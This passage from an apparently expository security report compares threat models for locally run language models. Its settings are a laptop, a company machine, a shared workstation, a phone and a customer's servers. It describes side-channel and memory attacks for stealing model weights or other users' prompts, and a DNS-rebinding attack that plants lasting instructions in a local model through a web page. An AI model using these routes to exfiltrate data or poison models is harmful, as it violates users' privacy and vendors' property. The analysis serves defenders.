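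Cyera also writes that Ollama accepts connections from the whole network by default, but SentinelLABS and Weiss and colleagues say it listens only on the local address by default. Cyera may have been thinking of Ollama's Docker image, which is set up differently. The disagreement affects how many machines outsiders could reach, but the plug-in can reach the server either way. On a laptop without the fix, the plug-in could have obtained pieces of the letters to the lawyer without sharing a core or practising on known answers.

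An attacker may even be able to reach a local model through a web page. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows configuration that exposes Ollama without a password. The attack uses DNS rebinding, in which a web address first leads to the attacker's site and then to a server on the visitor's side, so the browser treats the two as one site. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model. These findings don't show that anyone collected private prompts this way.

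### The example laptop

The owner would most likely copy the closed transcription network from the computer's memory, or keep running it inside the application if copying is too much trouble. Side channels matter only if the vendor uses an enclave.

The plug-in would most likely get the letters from the saved chat history. If the owner has turned history off, the plug-in can try to read the chatbot's memory on Windows or Fedora, or the screen on Windows. A side channel, most likely the embedding attack, looks most useful on an up-to-date Ubuntu laptop that uses Wayland and keeps no chat history.

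Even on that laptop, the plug-in can usually change the owner's files as well as read them. It might alter the chat application's settings so that future prompts pass through a program the attacker controls. The side channel is therefore worth the effort mainly for an attacker who wants to leave the owner's files untouched.

### A locked-down company laptop

Suppose an employer provides the laptop, keeps the administrator rights and lets only approved programs run. The employer can record an employee's prompts with ordinary monitoring software. Running the model in an enclave would do little to prevent this, because the software could still capture what the employee types and what appears on the screen.

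An outsider first needs to get code past the list of approved programs. An extension for an approved editor is a plausible way to do this if the company doesn't also control extensions. The extension runs with the employee's permissions and can open the employee's files, so a side channel would again be the attacker's last resort.

The employee might instead want to take the company's closed model home. They could copy it if the application stores the weights in a readable file, as Chrome did with Gemini Nano. On Windows, they could also read the weights from the application's memory if the company lets them run a tool that can do this. If neither works, timing measurements might reveal the architecture, but the employee would also need to run their own program to take them. Training another model to imitate the original's answers would probably be more useful, since the employee is already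 allowed to query it.

### A workstation shared by several accounts

An attacker has the strongest reason to use a side channel on a shared workstation, such as a laboratory computer where several people log in and use one model server. Ordinary permissions keep each user from reading the others' files, memory and screens, so a user who wants a colleague's conversations has fewer easy options. The most likely are an unpatched flaw like Bleeding Llama or a server log that the administrator forgot to protect.

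Once the administrator has closed those gaps, two of the attacks on text have no easier alternative. To save disk space, the administrator may keep one copy of a large model that every account can read, which provides the shared memory that the embedding attack needs without giving anyone access to the chats. The detokenization attack also suits this machine, because every user can legitimately query the server and so profile it. Weiss and colleagues include reconstructing answers meant for other users of the same server. They also tested programming answers, which such a workstation might well produce. On their desktop, with Phi-3-mini running in llama.cpp, the judge accepted 91% of the full reconstructions as doing the same job as the original code.

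That figure comes from measurements the researchers assembled afterwards, not from a busy server. On a real workstation, other users' jobs would add noise, and the server might mix several people's requests. The attacker can't choose where the server runs, but Hadad and Guri note that an ordinary program can watch which cores are busy and move itself next to them.

### A phone application

The person most likely to steal a closed model from a phone application is someone who downloads the application to a phone they control. They can unpack the model file if the developer left it unprotected, or recover the decrypted model from memory if the developer encrypted it. A malicious application on someone else's phone would have to break out of its sandbox to do the same, so an attacker would do better to use their own phone.

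An attacker who wanted to read someone's prompts would more likely use a malicious application that asks for permission than one that relies on timing signals. Android's accessibility permissions, which exist for tools such as screen readers, let an application read what other applications display, and criminals already use them to steal banking details. If the user refuses, the application can still measure some timing signals, but the experiments on shared memory and caches described earlier didn't recover private text from a language model on an ordinary phone.

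Running the whole model in TrustZone would keep an attacker with software access from reading it in memory. Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM to resist an attacker who controls the phone's normal operating system, reads its memory and storage, or uses other hardware in the phone to reach protected memory. They exclude side channels. They also exclude physical attacks on the memory because TrustZone doesn't encrypt it, so an owner with the right equipment might be able to read an exact copy of the weights from the memory chips.

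### A closed model on a customer's own servers

Some vendors deliver a closed model to a customer that won't send data outside, such as a bank. The customer's staff then administer the machines that hold the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing a model and defines five levels of security. It recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing (running the model in enclaves). The report is mainly about developers who guard their own weights. A vendor that ships a model to customers loses much of the first two protections, because each customer adds more machines and decides who can reach them.

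Without an enclave, the most likely thief is one of the customer's administrators, or an outsider who has stolen an administrator's password. Either can copy the weights from disk or memory. The vendor has to rely on its contract and perhaps a watermark, which may be more useful here than against a home user because the customer is a known company with something to lose.

If the processor and graphics chip both have a protected mode, the vendor can withhold the decryption key until remote attestation confirms that the model will run inside it. An attacker could then try to infer the weights from page accesses and instruction timing, but the demonstrations of weight theft against SGX used networks far smaller than a modern language model. Because the machines are in the customer's own building, the customer could also attack the hardware. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used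 equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered Intel attestation keys. A customer with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one and receive the model. This physical attack is probably cheaper than recovering billions of weights through software measurements, and it would yield an exact copy.

### Changing one assumption at a time

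An attacker who gains administrator rights usually no longer needs a side channel, but may need one again if the network runs inside an enclave. Each case in the table differs by one condition.

| Case | Change | Likeliest route afterwards | Side channel that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on the example laptop | The attacker's program runs under another account | A server flaw or badly set file permissions | Embedding lookups if the model file is readable, otherwise detokenization |
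| Transcription network | The vendor puts it in an enclave | Using it through the application | Page accesses, instruction counts and timing |
| Company laptop | The employee gains administrator rights | Copying the model from memory | None |
| Shared workstation | The administrator turns off simultaneous multithreading, so no two programs share a core at once | A server flaw, as before | Embedding lookups; the detokenization attack stops |
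| Shared workstation | The attacker gains administrator rights | Reading other users' files and memory | None |
| Phone application | The maker runs the model in TrustZone | Using it through the application, or a physical attack on the memory | Timing of the neural chip's jobs, for the architecture |
| Customer's servers | The vendor does without an enclave | Copying the weights from disk or memory | None |

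Running an untrusted program under a second account is the easiest of these changes for the laptop's owner to make. It keeps the program from reading the owner's files, memory and screen, which leaves the program's author with the slower and less reliable attacks. This approach works less well for a code editor, which is of little use unless it can open the owner's files.
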